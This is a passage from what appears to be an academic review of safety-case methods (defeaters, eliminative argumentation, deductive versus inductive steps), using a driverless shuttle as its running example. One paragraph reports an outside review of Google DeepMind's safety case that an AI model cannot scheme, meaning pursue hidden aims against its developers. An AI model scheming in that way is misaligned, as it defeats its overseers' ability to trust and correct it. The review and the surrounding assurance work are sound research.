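The doubt about the attendant is unresolved. Nobody has shown that people will become careless once they are used to the shuttle, but the developer has no evidence that they won't. The developer could repeat the hidden-attendant tests after six months to check.

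### What an open doubt does to the rest of the argument

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby give rules for working out how much of an argument a defeater affects. Under these rules, each claim is true, false or unsupported. A defeater that nobody has investigated makes the claim it targets unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim. If the developer refutes the defeater, the argument stands as if the defeater had never been raised. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies the same approach to AI models, so the targeted part of an argument remains unsupported if an investigation can neither confirm nor refute the defeater.

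A confirmed defeater usually makes a claim unsupported rather than false. If pedestrians turn out to be less careful without an attendant, the tests no longer show that the shuttle meets its target, but the shuttle may still meet it. Similarly, a false subclaim does not make the claim above it false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

In their worked example, an electrician who has installed a light argues that it is fine because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are fine. A defeater challenges the side claim that nothing else matters, because any of the three might work now and fail soon. The electrician answers that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, which removes the worry about the bulb but not about the switch or the wiring. The defeater therefore still stands, and the top claim is unsupported. The example also shows that "fine" was too vague, since the customer wants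 a light that will keep working.

These rules make a doubt hard to ignore, because one unanswered defeater keeps the whole case open. People still have to judge whether a doubt is reasonable and whether an answer is good enough. Under the rules for GSN, experts also judge how a defeater affects the rest of the argument.

### Eliminative argumentation

Most safety cases collect reasons to believe that a system is safe, whereas the approach now known as *eliminative argumentation* concentrates on reasons to doubt it. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed this approach at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and first set it out in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012). Confidence in a claim grows as developers identify reasons for doubt and remove them, so a passed test increases confidence only if it removes a doubt.

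Their main example is the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that nobody will misread the markings on the keys, and the evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguity and logs that contain no user errors. They list six doubts:

- The experts may have reviewed an old design.
- The review process may have been poor.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
- There may have been too few trials.
- The users may have been untypical.
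- The conditions may have been untypical.

In the example, the developer has removed the first four of six doubts. Confidence is then written "4|6", which Goodenough and colleagues read as "four out of six" and say is not a fraction or a probability. The developer can work next on the two doubts that remain.

The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 criticised induction that simply lists favourable cases. In the twentieth century the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed the idea into a way of grading evidence, and David Schum extended it to chains of reasoning such as witness testimony. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) traces this history for NASA. Cohen's example was Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can distinguish colours. Von Frisch put sugar on blue card, and the bees came back to it. They might have been following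 a smell or a shape, so he varied those too. Repeating the original experiment could have exposed a mistake in it but could not have ruled out smell.

The shuttle's tests have the same limitation. Under the 3/n rule, another 10,000 encounters on dry days lower the bound on the failure rate if the tests match service conditions. In eliminative argumentation, they reduce the doubt that there were too few tests, but not the doubts about rain, darkness or the attendant. The two approaches complement each other because the statistical calculation depends on side claims that can be examined with eliminative argumentation.

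### Can a developer do well by listing few doubts?

Goodenough and colleagues treat confidence as total when every identified doubt has been removed. Suppose one developer thinks of two doubts and removes both, while another thinks of 50 and removes 47. The first developer's confidence is written as 2|2 and the second's as 47|50, although the second has almost certainly examined its system better. They advise readers to pay more attention to the number of doubts left than to the total, but that still favors the first developer, who has none left, over the second, who has three.

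Their keypad example gives a better reply. Its argument includes the rule that the keypad is acceptable if the developer has dealt with all identified design errors. They attach an undercutting defeater to this rule, namely that the developer may not have identified all the relevant errors. The list of doubts therefore includes a doubt about its own completeness, and a developer with a short list has to explain why it is short. This works only if someone insists on listing that doubt and examines the explanation.

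Graydon objects to counting doubts. In Cohen's system, investigators rank the possible sources of error by importance, and each test includes all the earlier ones. Passing four tests is therefore better than passing three, although nobody can say by how much. Goodenough and colleagues drop the ranking and count all doubts equally, so a developer who has ruled out a trivial doubt may get the same score, 1|2, as one who has ruled out a grave doubt. The score also depends on how finely someone divides the doubts. Graydon cites an example from an earlier report by Goodenough's group, in which the same claim and evidence give 1|2 under one division and 3|4 under another.

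Goodenough and colleagues reply that sensible developers would not pad the list with trivial doubts, just as they would not list trivial hazards. But a developer who wants approval has a reason to pad it. Graydon recommends giving the measure a different name from Cohen's and studying its validity before anyone relies on it. The number seems to add little, and an assessor would learn more from a list of the remaining doubts and an account of how the developer searched for them.

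### Indefeasibility as a stopping rule

Anyone can raise doubts indefinitely, so the search needs a stopping point. Goodenough and colleagues stop when no further doubt seems credible. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a stricter-sounding standard called *indefeasibility*. An argument is indefeasible if its developer has examined every known doubt and no credible new information would change the conclusion. The developer may accept some doubts instead of removing them if it does so knowingly.

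In the 2017 talk *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?*, Rushby explains the standard with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but she never considered that the clock might have stopped. A developer can likewise be right by luck that its shuttle is safe, and would then have no reason to expect its next shuttle to be safe.

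Rushby distinguishes weak evidence from missing evidence. Running few tests lowers confidence by an amount that a statistician may be able to calculate. But if the developer never considered that the method of judging the tests might be wrong, learning that it is wrong can destroy confidence altogether. The standard is meant to rule out such gaps, whose size is unknown.

Nobody can be certain that an argument meets this standard. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby say that hazard analysis "can never be declared perfect". Rushby answers that a developer can have evidence of completeness without certainty. That evidence would describe which method of hazard analysis the developer used, how carefully they applied it, which standards they followed and how well the method has performed in the past. Rushby writes that this "transforms a gap into evidence there is no gap", which an assessor can weigh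 like any other evidence. He expects the objection that this is a trick, and denies it.

The answer is reasonable, but it replaces one inductive step with another, because the assessor must now infer how well a method worked on this system from how well it worked on earlier ones. Engineers have decades of experience with aircraft software but only a short record with driverless vehicles. Rushby accepts that the usual approach to safety assurance depends on both the system and its surroundings being predictable, whereas a self-driving car may have an opaque vision system and must deal with other road users whom nobody can model well.

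Rushby considers whether developers should keep the standard and accept much weaker evidence, or give it up and learn from crashes. A third option is to rely on monitors and backups, because developers may be able to establish a modest property, such as stopping when a sensor fails, even if they cannot predict everything the vehicle will do. Rushby would keep the standard because it makes developers try to think of everything.

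That argument is about how the standard affects developers, and it holds even if no developer can ever know that it has met the standard. In practice, indefeasibility is more useful for showing that a developer must keep searching than for showing that it can stop. One credible doubt that nobody has examined, such as the one about the attendant, is enough to show that the argument falls short. But if no such doubt remains, the developer may have searched thoroughly or may just have lacked imagination. Deciding which doubts are credible also takes a lot of judgement, and the "insane hypothetical" remark at Cruise suggests that a developer should not be the only one to decide which doubts deserve an answer.

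### Arguing against one's own case

Developers are poorly placed to find flaws in their own arguments. People tend to notice and favour evidence for what they already believe (*confirmation bias*), and a developer who has spent years on a shuttle usually believes it is safe. Rushby considers this bias the main concern about safety cases.

One remedy is a *counter-case*, an argument that tries to show that the claim is false. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest it in their 2021 templates as a way to find sources of doubt. Writing a counter-case is easier than the developer's task because it requires finding only one way the shuttle could miss its target, while the developer has to rule out every way.

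The earlier calculation about night-time tests is a small counter-case, because it is an attempt to find a shuttle that could pass all 30,000 tests and still fail far too often. A team told to confirm that the shuttle was safe might have stopped at the 30,000 successes, while one told to refute this would have looked for the conditions with the fewest tests.

BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes a similar practice at a company that makes software for safety-critical systems. Its engineers record every doubt they have and argue that the system is unsafe, so that confirmation bias helps them find problems. They then try to eliminate the doubts. The company reports that this exposed weaknesses in its arguments. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby also cite teams that report using eliminative argumentation successfully on real systems. These users' accounts of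 their own work show that the approach is practical, but they can't show how many flaws the same engineers would have found with an ordinary review, or how many they missed even with this approach.

To compare reviewing an argument with trying to refute it, a developer could give the same argument to two similar teams and assign one task to each. The developer would then have to investigate every doubt either team raised, since a team told to attack an argument may raise more false alarms as well as find more real flaws.

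### Templates and decompositions

A template gives the developer an argument structure and often a list of typical doubts. The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, machine-learned sensors and later changes to the system, and include tables of defeaters and possible responses. They tested the templates by presenting parts at two workshops with experts from the British defence ministry, the United States and Germany. Such feedback can improve a template, but it doesn't measure how often someone using the template overlooks a flaw.

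Rushby gives a good reason to prefer shared arguments. An argument written for a single system will probably be unreliable, because too few people have challenged it. Many reviewers can examine a standard argument over the years, and each new user benefits from knowing the flaws they find. But a developer may also copy a standard argument without checking that it fits the system. If the shuttle's developer copied a template written for vehicles with a safety driver, they would overlook what happens when there isn't one.

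In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, propose a scheme to "identify a complete set of safety arguments". They criticise the 2021 templates for lacking a universal scheme to guide developers through every part of the argument. Their scheme divides development into requirements, testing and the period after deployment, and divides each of these into its stages. At every stage, the developer considers six factors taken from quality control in manufacturing: people, machine, method, material, measurement and environment.

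If each of the three phases had five stages, the six factors would produce 90 boxes to fill in. Someone who works through all of them is less likely to forget a whole topic, such as the training of the remote assistants. But like MISRA's four states, the grid is complete only as a set of headings, and a box can still be missing some doubts. The "Environment" box at the requirements stage, for example, might contain rain and darkness but not a person lying in the road.

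Chen and colleagues apply the scheme to a self-driving vehicle that uses a single AI system to turn sensor input into driving commands. A case study like this can show that engineers are able to use the grid. To support the claim of completeness, Chen and colleagues would have to take arguments with known flaws, preferably flaws that caused accidents, and have people who don't know the flaws fill in the boxes.

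Reviewers can also start from doubts that other people have raised. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts published defeaters into seven categories. It draws on a search of two decades of literature, which often turned up partial safety cases that did not mention defeaters. The final sample was six safety arguments from ten papers, including some that the research team had itself written for small drones. The categories can serve as a checklist, but six arguments are a small sample, and a list of published doubts leaves out those that nobody has raised.

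### Keeping a record of each doubt

Reviewers can lose a doubt as well as miss it. A developer may answer a defeater correctly, forget why the answer worked, and later change the system in a way that makes it wrong. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard record to prevent this. From 46 papers and their own experience, they derived 16 things that a good record should contain, and arranged them under six questions. For the doubt about the shuttle's attendant, the record might look like this:

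| Question | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| What is the doubt, and how did someone find it? | People may step out more often when no attendant is visible; raised during a review of the test videos |
| Who raised it? | An independent specialist in pedestrian behaviour |
| When? | Before approval, for software version 4.2 |
| Where does it apply? | The step from test encounters to encounters in service, on the whole route |
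| Why does it matter? | More sudden crossings would make the tests easier than real use |
| How has the developer responded? | 3,000 encounters with the attendant hidden; still open; repeat after six months |

Gohar and colleagues also want the record to include rejected arguments, because a later reviewer may have the same doubt and need to know why someone dismissed it. They require a trigger for reexamining the doubt as well, which here could be any change in how often people step out in front of the shuttle.

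They tried the cards in two case studies from different fields and report that the cards exposed hidden assumptions and gaps in reasoning. They leave user studies to future work, so the evidence so far is about whether the format is usable, and it is unknown whether reviewers find more flaws with it. A reviewer who never thinks of the attendant will not fill in a card about her, so the cards are more likely to help with doubts people have already had, especially after a software update or a change of staff.

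### Automated review

Software can check some properties of an argument that human readers find tiring to check. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for this. The developer breaks each statement into an object, a property and an environment, as in "the shuttle / yields to pedestrians / on its route in all seasons". The tool then translates the whole argument into formal logical rules and searches for contradictions and missing support. If the evidence covered version 4.1 in summer but the claim covered version 4.2 all year, a suitable rule could flag both mismatches.

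Murugesan and colleagues' introductory example is an argument meant to convince a father that a student called Tim is a safe driver. According to one document, Tim has never had an accident, but a testimonial mentions a minor one that nobody reported. A consistency check could find that conflict. The argument also omits the condition of Tim's car. A program can detect this omission only if somebody has given it a rule that safe driving requires a sound car, so it is better at finding contradictions than missing topics. Murugesan and colleagues demonstrated their tool on the argument for an open-source drone and evaluated it on industrial cases from aviation and nuclear power. To estimate how much the tool misses, they would need to test it on arguments whose flaws someone else had already established.

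Language models can process ordinary prose, which avoids most of the translation work. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) turned established review criteria into formal rules, wrote instructions based on them, and had four models review safety and other assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 gave the best reviews, followed by GPT-4.1, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models could detect and describe some real problems, but they also reported some that didn't exist and often made comments too general to help the developer. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to check and refine the reviews.

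All four models are now well behind the best available, so current ones may do considerably better. The scoring method is a more lasting limitation. Yu and colleagues used three numerical measures, coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and a review can score well on all of them while missing the most dangerous flaw in the argument. To rely on a model, an assessor needs to know what share of real flaws it finds and how many of its warnings are false.

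Missed gaps and false alarms both matter. Suppose an argument has 10 real gaps and a model generates 50 doubts, 7 of which correspond to real gaps. It missed 3 gaps and produced 43 false alarms. If each false alarm takes two hours to investigate, that adds up to 86 hours, which may be worthwhile to find seven gaps in a vehicle's safety case. But under the rules described above, every open doubt leaves part of the argument unsupported. A developer with 43 false alarms to clear may start dismissing doubts without much thought, and could dismiss some of the seven that correspond to real gaps.

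The developer should also avoid using the same model to write and review the argument, because a model that left the attendant out when writing may not flag the omission when reviewing.

### How well do human reviewers find flaws?

There seems to be little controlled evidence on how many flaws human reviewers find, so expert review may not be a reliable standard for judging the software. Reviewers also work under difficult conditions. Yu and colleagues mention that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They summarise a warning by Tim Kelly, who helped develop GSN, that reviewers may have to extract the argument from the documents before they can assess it. Reviewers may then spend their time on presentation and never assess the reasoning. They usually know less about the system than its developers do, so they may not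 recognise an unusual assumption.

Kelly's review method has four stages. Reviewers first make sure they understand the argument, then check that it follows the rules of the notation, then check that it is stated fully enough to be assessed, and finally criticise its content. The order makes sense, but a reviewer who runs short of time will cut the last stage, which matters most.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model cannot scheme, that is, pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, searched every element for defeaters, and then criticised each other's work. The team found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, missing side claims, unresolved defeaters and evidence that was not properly connected to the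 claims.

The review shows that outsiders can find many problems in a leading AI company's argument, but not what share of the problems they found, because the total is unknown. The two reviewers saved time by dividing the branches between them. If both had worked through the same branch separately, the overlap between their lists would have given a rough estimate of how many problems they had both missed.

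An assessor can measure reviewers more directly by planting flaws. For the shuttle, someone could take a copy of the argument and make 20 changes, such as deleting the side claim about the software version or citing a test log from the wrong month. A reviewer who doesn't know about the changes and finds 12 of them has a detection rate of 60%. Two such reviewers would together find 84% if they missed flaws independently, and less if they tended to miss the same ones. The assessor could also use the same copy to compare people and language models fairly, including their false alarms. The detection rate would apply only to the kinds of flaw that somebody thought of planting. A deleted side claim is probably easier to notice than one the developer never wrote, so real gaps may be harder to find than the test suggests.

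## Should every step in the argument be made deductive?

When reviewers find an unstated premise in the shuttle's argument, they can ask the developer to write it down. Some specialists want the developer to keep adding premises until each conclusion must be true if its premises are. Others think safety arguments are inductive by nature, and want the developer to explain why each step is strong enough to rely on.

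The developer could write the shuttle's step from tests to service either way. The inductive version is:

- Premise: in encounters like those in the tests, the shuttle fails to yield less than once in 10,000.
- Conclusion: very probably, the same will be true in service.

The deductive version adds a side claim and drops "very probably":

- Premise: in encounters like those in the tests, the shuttle fails to yield less than once in 10,000.
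- Side claim: the shuttle fails no more often in service than in encounters like those in the tests.
- Conclusion: in service, the shuttle will fail to yield less than once in 10,000 encounters.

In the deductive version, the conclusion must be true if both premises are. But the developer now has to defend the side claim, which contains all the uncertainty of the inductive version.

### The case for deductive steps

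In the 2020 manifesto for their approach, Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby ask for reasoning that is "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". A developer who cannot make a step deductive must acknowledge the gap and give it special attention, for example with the placeholder side claim described earlier.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, treat the whole argument as a proof whose premises are the reasoning steps and the claims at the bottom of the tree. Readers accept a reasoning step because they understand why the subclaims imply the claim above them, and they accept a bottom claim because of the evidence for it. Uncertainty about the world therefore enters through the evidence, including the evidence for side claims.

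The view behind this is *natural language deductivism*, which holds that the conclusion of an argument in ordinary language must follow from its premises, as in a mathematical proof. Unlike in mathematics, the premises only have to be reasonable or plausible, so the conclusion is only reasonable or plausible too. The name began as a pejorative, meant to stress that people do not argue this way. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt it "with pride", answering that they are concerned with safety cases, not everyday argument.

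*On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (Rushby, 2015) gives two reasons for making reasoning steps deductive. One is that safety cases are too large for anyone to grasp as a whole, so reviewers have to check them piece by piece. They can check a deductive step on its own by asking whether the subclaims imply the claim. They also have to check that each claim means the same thing where the developer establishes it and where the developer uses it. An inductive step leaves a gap, and reviewers have to look elsewhere in the case to see whether anything fills it.

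Rushby's other reason is that nobody can tell how large the gap in an inductive step is. Either adding some missing premise would make the step deductive, or the step is a fallacy. Developers who know anything about that premise should add it, and if they know nothing about it, they cannot estimate how doubtful it is.

This second reason is too sweeping, because statisticians routinely measure the gap in one kind of inductive step. The 5% in the rule of three, for example, measures how likely a shuttle that just misses its target is to pass by luck. Rushby could reply that this calculation is part of weighing the evidence, where his scheme allows uncertainty. The reason is more convincing for the step from tests to service, since no formula gives the chance that the two differ in a way nobody has thought of.

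Requiring deductive steps also forces developers to word their claims precisely. In an example Bloomfield and Rushby base on reliability tests for nuclear systems, an analyst starts with the claim that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way don't count, so this implies nothing about reliability. The analyst changes the claim to "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures". The shuttle's developer would need the same wording if it had restarted its count after a failure.

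A related rule is to separate what the evidence measures from what the developer wants to know. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate it with American warplanes in the Second World War. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines, because the figures covered only planes that had survived, and planes hit badly in the engines had not come back. Anyone who writes "the fuselage has the most damage" and "armour on the fuselage will save the most planes" as separate claims has to explain how one leads to the other.

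In an argument of this form, software can check that the tree is connected and that every branch ends in evidence or a stated assumption, but only people can judge whether the subclaims imply the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby's tool treats every step as sound until a user objects, so an assessor should ask who has read each step.

A driverless shuttle is a hard case for this approach. Bloomfield and Rushby mainly have in mind conventional systems such as flight controls, which their developers understand almost completely, and they deal with machine learning elsewhere. Rushby also speculated that it would be easier to construct deductive arguments that software is correct than that a system is safe. The shuttle's developer has to argue that the shuttle is safe, and it relies on a neural network that nobody fully understands.

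### Toulmin's model of argument

The alternative view has its centre at the University of York and draws on the model of argument that Stephen Toulmin published in the 1950s. Hawkins lists its six elements, which would look like this for the shuttle:

| Element | Role | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | The facts that support the claim | The shuttle yielded in all 30,000 test encounters |
| Claim | The conclusion | In service, it will fail to yield in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters |
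| Warrant | The reason why the data support the claim | Encounters in the tests are a good guide to encounters in service |
| Backing | Support for the warrant | Pedestrian counts in each season match the test log |
| Rebuttal | An exception, in which the claim might be false | People may step out more often when they see no attendant |
| Qualifier | How strongly the data support the claim | "Very probably" |

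A warrant plays much the same role as a side claim, but it does not have to guarantee the conclusion. The developer can list an exception as a rebuttal and adjust the qualifier. If the developer discovers that people step out more often when there is no attendant, a Toulmin-style argument becomes weaker. In the deductive version, the same discovery could show that the side claim is false, and the argument would then not support its conclusion at all until the developer repaired it.

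Rushby calls Toulmin's influence on safety cases "unfortunate". In logic, anyone who accepts A and that A implies B must also accept B, whatever A and B are about. Reviewers can therefore judge the reasoning separately from the subject matter. Rushby says Toulmin gave up this separation to deal with fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises.

This may be a fair criticism of Toulmin's philosophy, but it is a weaker criticism of how safety engineers use his model. Hawkins mainly takes from the model the idea that developers should look for rebuttals at every level of the argument while they are writing it. A developer who wanted every step to be deductive could do the same.

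### A separate argument for confidence

If inductive steps are unavoidable, the developer still has to show that each one is strong enough. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposes that developers write two linked arguments. In the *safety argument*, the developer explains how they have dealt with each hazard, using only claims about the system and its parts. In the *confidence argument*, they give the reasons to trust the safety argument, such as the quality of the test plan or the tools. Hawkins and colleagues say that engineers who mix the two tend to write long, rambling arguments full of material added "just in case", and that gaps become hard to spot.

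The confidence argument connects to the safety argument at marked places, which Hawkins and colleagues call *assurance claim points*. Each marks something that the safety argument asserts without proof. The shuttle's argument would need at least three:

- *An inference:* why do results from the tests support a claim about service?
- *Context:* why should a reader trust the list of the kinds of encounter on the route?
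- *Evidence:* why should a reader trust the test logs?

For each assertion, the developer has to show that there are good grounds for it, that they have identified the remaining uncertainties, and that these are too small to cause concern. Hawkins and colleagues call such a gap in the developer's knowledge an *assurance deficit*. For example, if nobody has analysed a program for infinite loops, an analysis might find one and refute a claim in the safety argument. Reviewers can therefore use a list of deficits to decide where to look for evidence against the system.

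Hawkins applies the method to an insulin pump. The hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. A reviewer might object that the log could be incomplete. The developer responds with a confidence argument about how it compiled the log and a procedure for reporting new hazards once patients use the pump. Experience with earlier pumps then reveals another hazard, an allergic reaction to the materials, and the developer adds it to the log.

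That repairs the list, but the process that produced the list missed a hazard that users of other pumps had already experienced. Until the developer explains why, an assessor should put less trust in any confidence argument that relies on that process.

Rushby objects that claims meant only to raise confidence open "Pandora's Box", because nobody can tell when there are enough of them. A developer may be tempted to add many such claims to support a weak step. The separation that Hawkins and colleagues propose reduces this temptation, since each confidence argument has to support one marked assertion, but it does not settle how much confidence is enough. Hawkins and colleagues treat numbers as optional, so the assessor has to judge whether the remaining uncertainties are small.

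### Different kinds of reasoning for different parts

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* rejects the idea that one kind of reasoning can carry a whole safety case for AI. It describes five kinds, each suited to different parts of the argument:

| Kind | How it works | Example from the shuttle | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deductive | The conclusion must be true if the premises are | The shuttle cannot move while a door is open; a door is open; so it cannot move | A premise may be false |
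| Inductive (narrow sense) | Passes from observed cases to a general rule | The shuttle yielded at the 12 crossings tested, so it yields at every crossing on the route | The other crossings may be different |
| Statistical | Estimates a quantity and the uncertainty about it | 30,000 clean encounters give a bound of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence | The encounters may not be independent |
| Abductive | Infers the explanation that best fits the observations | The shuttle failed to stop for a woman pushing a bicycle because a lens was dirty | Another explanation may be the true one |
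| Analogical | Carries a conclusion over from a similar case | The same model runs safely in another town, so it will be safe here | The towns may differ in a way that matters |

The last four are all inductive in the broad sense. They are worth distinguishing because an assessor has to ask different questions about each. The 2026 paper therefore calls for developers to declare which kind of reasoning supports which claim, and to show that they have met the conditions for using it.

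It also asks them to justify each change from one kind of reasoning to another. The dirty lens, for instance, is only a hypothesis at first, because the bicycle might have hidden the woman's outline. The developer could send a person with a bicycle across a test track in front of a clean lens, and a person without one in front of a dirty lens. If the shuttle repeatedly fails only when the lens is dirty, the results support the hypothesis.

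The labels can mislead, though, as two of the paper's examples show. In its example of deductive reasoning, a document-evaluation system passes its checks on policy, testing, controls and monitoring and is therefore "acceptable and safe". That follows only if every system that passes all four sets of checks is safe, a premise the example does not state. In its example of statistical reasoning, a system has an estimated risk score of 0.18, which is below the permitted 0.25. The comparison is simple arithmetic, and all the uncertainty is in the estimate of 0.18. In both examples, an assessor would learn more by asking which premise is missing or uncertain than by reading the label.

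### Does an added premise only move the induction?

The main objection to making every step deductive is that it is too easy. Anyone can turn an inductive step into a deductive one by adding the premise "if all this is true, then so is the conclusion". This makes the step valid without making the shuttle any safer. The premise "all relevant factors are covered" is only a little better, because the developer who was unsure whether the test results would carry over to service is now just as unsure whether the list covers every factor that matters.

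Rushby concedes that the argument as a whole remains inductive, because the proposal moves all the uncertainty into the evidence without removing any. If the evidence is too weak for a claim, a developer could lower the standard of evidence and accept the claim anyway, or settle for a weaker claim that only suggests the conclusion. One could argue that there is no real difference between these options. Rushby prefers to lower the standard for a practical reason, which is that engineers can check deductive steps rigorously but have no rigorous way to check inductive ones.

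The added premise can be harder to believe than the conclusion. The side claim at the start of this section is that the shuttle fails no more often in service than in the tests. An assessor might doubt this because people may be less careful when there is no attendant. The same assessor might still expect the shuttle to meet its target, because it is probably much better than required. The strict side claim would then make the safety case look weaker than it is.

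The developer can deal with this by choosing a weaker side claim and supporting it with a stronger test result:

- Subclaim: in encounters like those in the tests, the shuttle fails to yield less than once in 20,000.
- Side claim: the failure rate in service is at most twice the rate in such encounters.
- Conclusion: in service, the shuttle will fail to yield less than once in 10,000 encounters.

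By the rule of three, the subclaim needs 60,000 clean encounters instead of 30,000, but the side claim can then be true even if tests and service differ somewhat. Suppose the shuttle would fail only when someone steps out suddenly, and that people do so in 5% of test encounters. If nothing else changes, the side claim is false only if people step out suddenly in more than 10% of encounters in service. The developer can check this by hiding the attendant and counting how often people step out suddenly.

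The best reply to the objection is that the deductive version makes the developer choose a number, which the inductive version would not have done. Doubts then "have nowhere to hide", as Bloomfield and Rushby put it. The premise may be as uncertain as the step it replaced, but a reviewer can now see and challenge it, and the developer can test or change it.

The reply works well for specific side claims and less well for general ones. A general claim such as "nothing else matters" gives reviewers a place to record a new doubt, but it doesn't help them think of one. Like the placeholder side claim, it shows that there is a gap but not how large the gap is. The usual evidence for it is a careful search, which supports it only inductively.

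A valid argument can also look more certain than it is. Suppose the developer's only support for "nothing else matters" is a one-page record of a workshop. Every step above that claim may be faultless, and an assessor could spend a week checking those steps without examining the weak support beneath them. Rushby wrote in 2015 that experiments were needed to evaluate the proposal. A useful experiment would be to write the same flawed argument in both styles and compare how many of the flaws reviewers find in each.

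### Inductive steps in safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, face the same problem because they also have to infer behaviour in use from behaviour in tests. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies Assurance 2.0 to such a model but interprets natural language deductivism less strictly. It counts an argument as sound if the deductive steps are valid and the inductive steps cross a preset threshold of probability or credibility. Inductive steps are therefore a normal part of the finished argument, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby want to replace them wherever they can.

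The paper's example concerns the risk that a model helps someone carry out a new kind of cyberattack. One claim is that the company would detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three subclaims, about monitoring, revision of the safety case and an emergency protocol, imply this claim only together with a side claim that these activities follow one another without delay. A successful test of the emergency protocol supports one of the subclaims, given a further side claim that the test was representative of real conditions. A defeater for that further side claim is that staff may not follow the protocol under pressure. The shuttle's argument has the same weak point, since people may behave differently outside the tests.

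Another step in the example is much harder to defend. It infers that an attack carried out with the help of AI will not cause more than a billion dollars of damage within seven days of its detection, because no new kind of attack has done so in the past. A side claim cites a separate theory to justify this inference. But the question is whether AI will make attacks worse than past ones, so the inference is only as strong as that theory. The paper offers these details as hypothetical illustrations and does not claim that the argument is strong.

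It was still an improvement on the published template that it expanded. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that the template went straight from evidence to the claim that there was no risk from new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument to explain why the evidence was enough. They object because the reader cannot see the inference at all. They work at York, so they are not people who want every step to be deductive.

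### What the choice changes for an assessor

In practice, the two sides would ask the shuttle's developer for much of the same material. Both accept that the argument as a whole is inductive, and both want the developer to state why each step holds and to look for exceptions. For evidence that a hazard list is complete, Bloomfield and Rushby would look at how the developer searched for hazards, and so would Hawkins. The developer could file the same report on that search under a side claim or in a confidence argument.

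The assessor's work differs more:

- *If the steps are deductive,* the assessor tries to imagine a situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A single such situation is enough to reject the step, however unlikely it is. The assessor then weighs the evidence for each side claim and should spend the most time on the broadest ones.
- *If the steps are inductive and have a separate confidence argument,* finding an exception is not enough. The assessor has to judge how likely the exception is and how much harm it could do. They also have to consider whether small uncertainties at many points add up to a large one.
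- *If the developer combines several kinds of reasoning,* the assessor has to check that each label is correct, that the developer has met the conditions for that kind, and that nothing goes wrong where one kind takes over from another.

The choice also affects how a developer can reduce the work on less dangerous parts of the system. DO-178C, for example, sets 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software but only 26 for much less critical software. A developer could drop a subclaim from an inductive argument and accept a weaker conclusion, but a deductive step fails if it loses a subclaim it needs. Rushby would let the developer keep the subclaim and support it with less evidence, or restructure the argument. An assessor comparing two versions of a deductive case should therefore look for claims supported by less evidence, as well as missing claims.

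For the shuttle, the deductive form is worth the effort in the step from tests to service, because it produced a side claim that the developer can partly test. The step from 30,000 clean encounters to a bound on the failure rate is better left statistical. The statistical version gives the assessor the probability of such a clean record if the shuttle only just missed its target, which is 5%. Making the step deductive would replace that figure with a bare assertion that the record was not due to luck.

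## How should the remaining doubt be expressed and updated?

Some doubt will remain however the shuttle's developer arranges the argument, and the assessor needs to know how much there is and where it lies. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can capture this doubt. A claim may be probable even when the evidence for it is weak, and small doubts about each premise can add up to make a long argument doubtful.

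### Weight of evidence

Suppose the developer claims that the shuttle detects people in dark clothing at night early enough to stop. The evidence is that the shuttle passed a test with a dummy on a closed track. It had a 95% chance of passing if the claim is true, but still a 40% chance if the claim is false, perhaps because the track is better lit than the street.

A *confirmation measure* expresses how strongly evidence e favours a claim c. One such measure, due to John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is

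(P(e|c) − P(e|not c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|not c))

where P(e|c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The result lies between −1 and 1. For the track test it is (0.95 − 0.40) / (0.95 + 0.40), or about 0.41. If the track were so bright that even a poor shuttle would pass 95% of the time, the result would be zero.

The two probabilities are also equal for Bloomfield and Rushby's test oracle, which engineers had validated only against the old requirements, so more validation of the same kind would add no weight.

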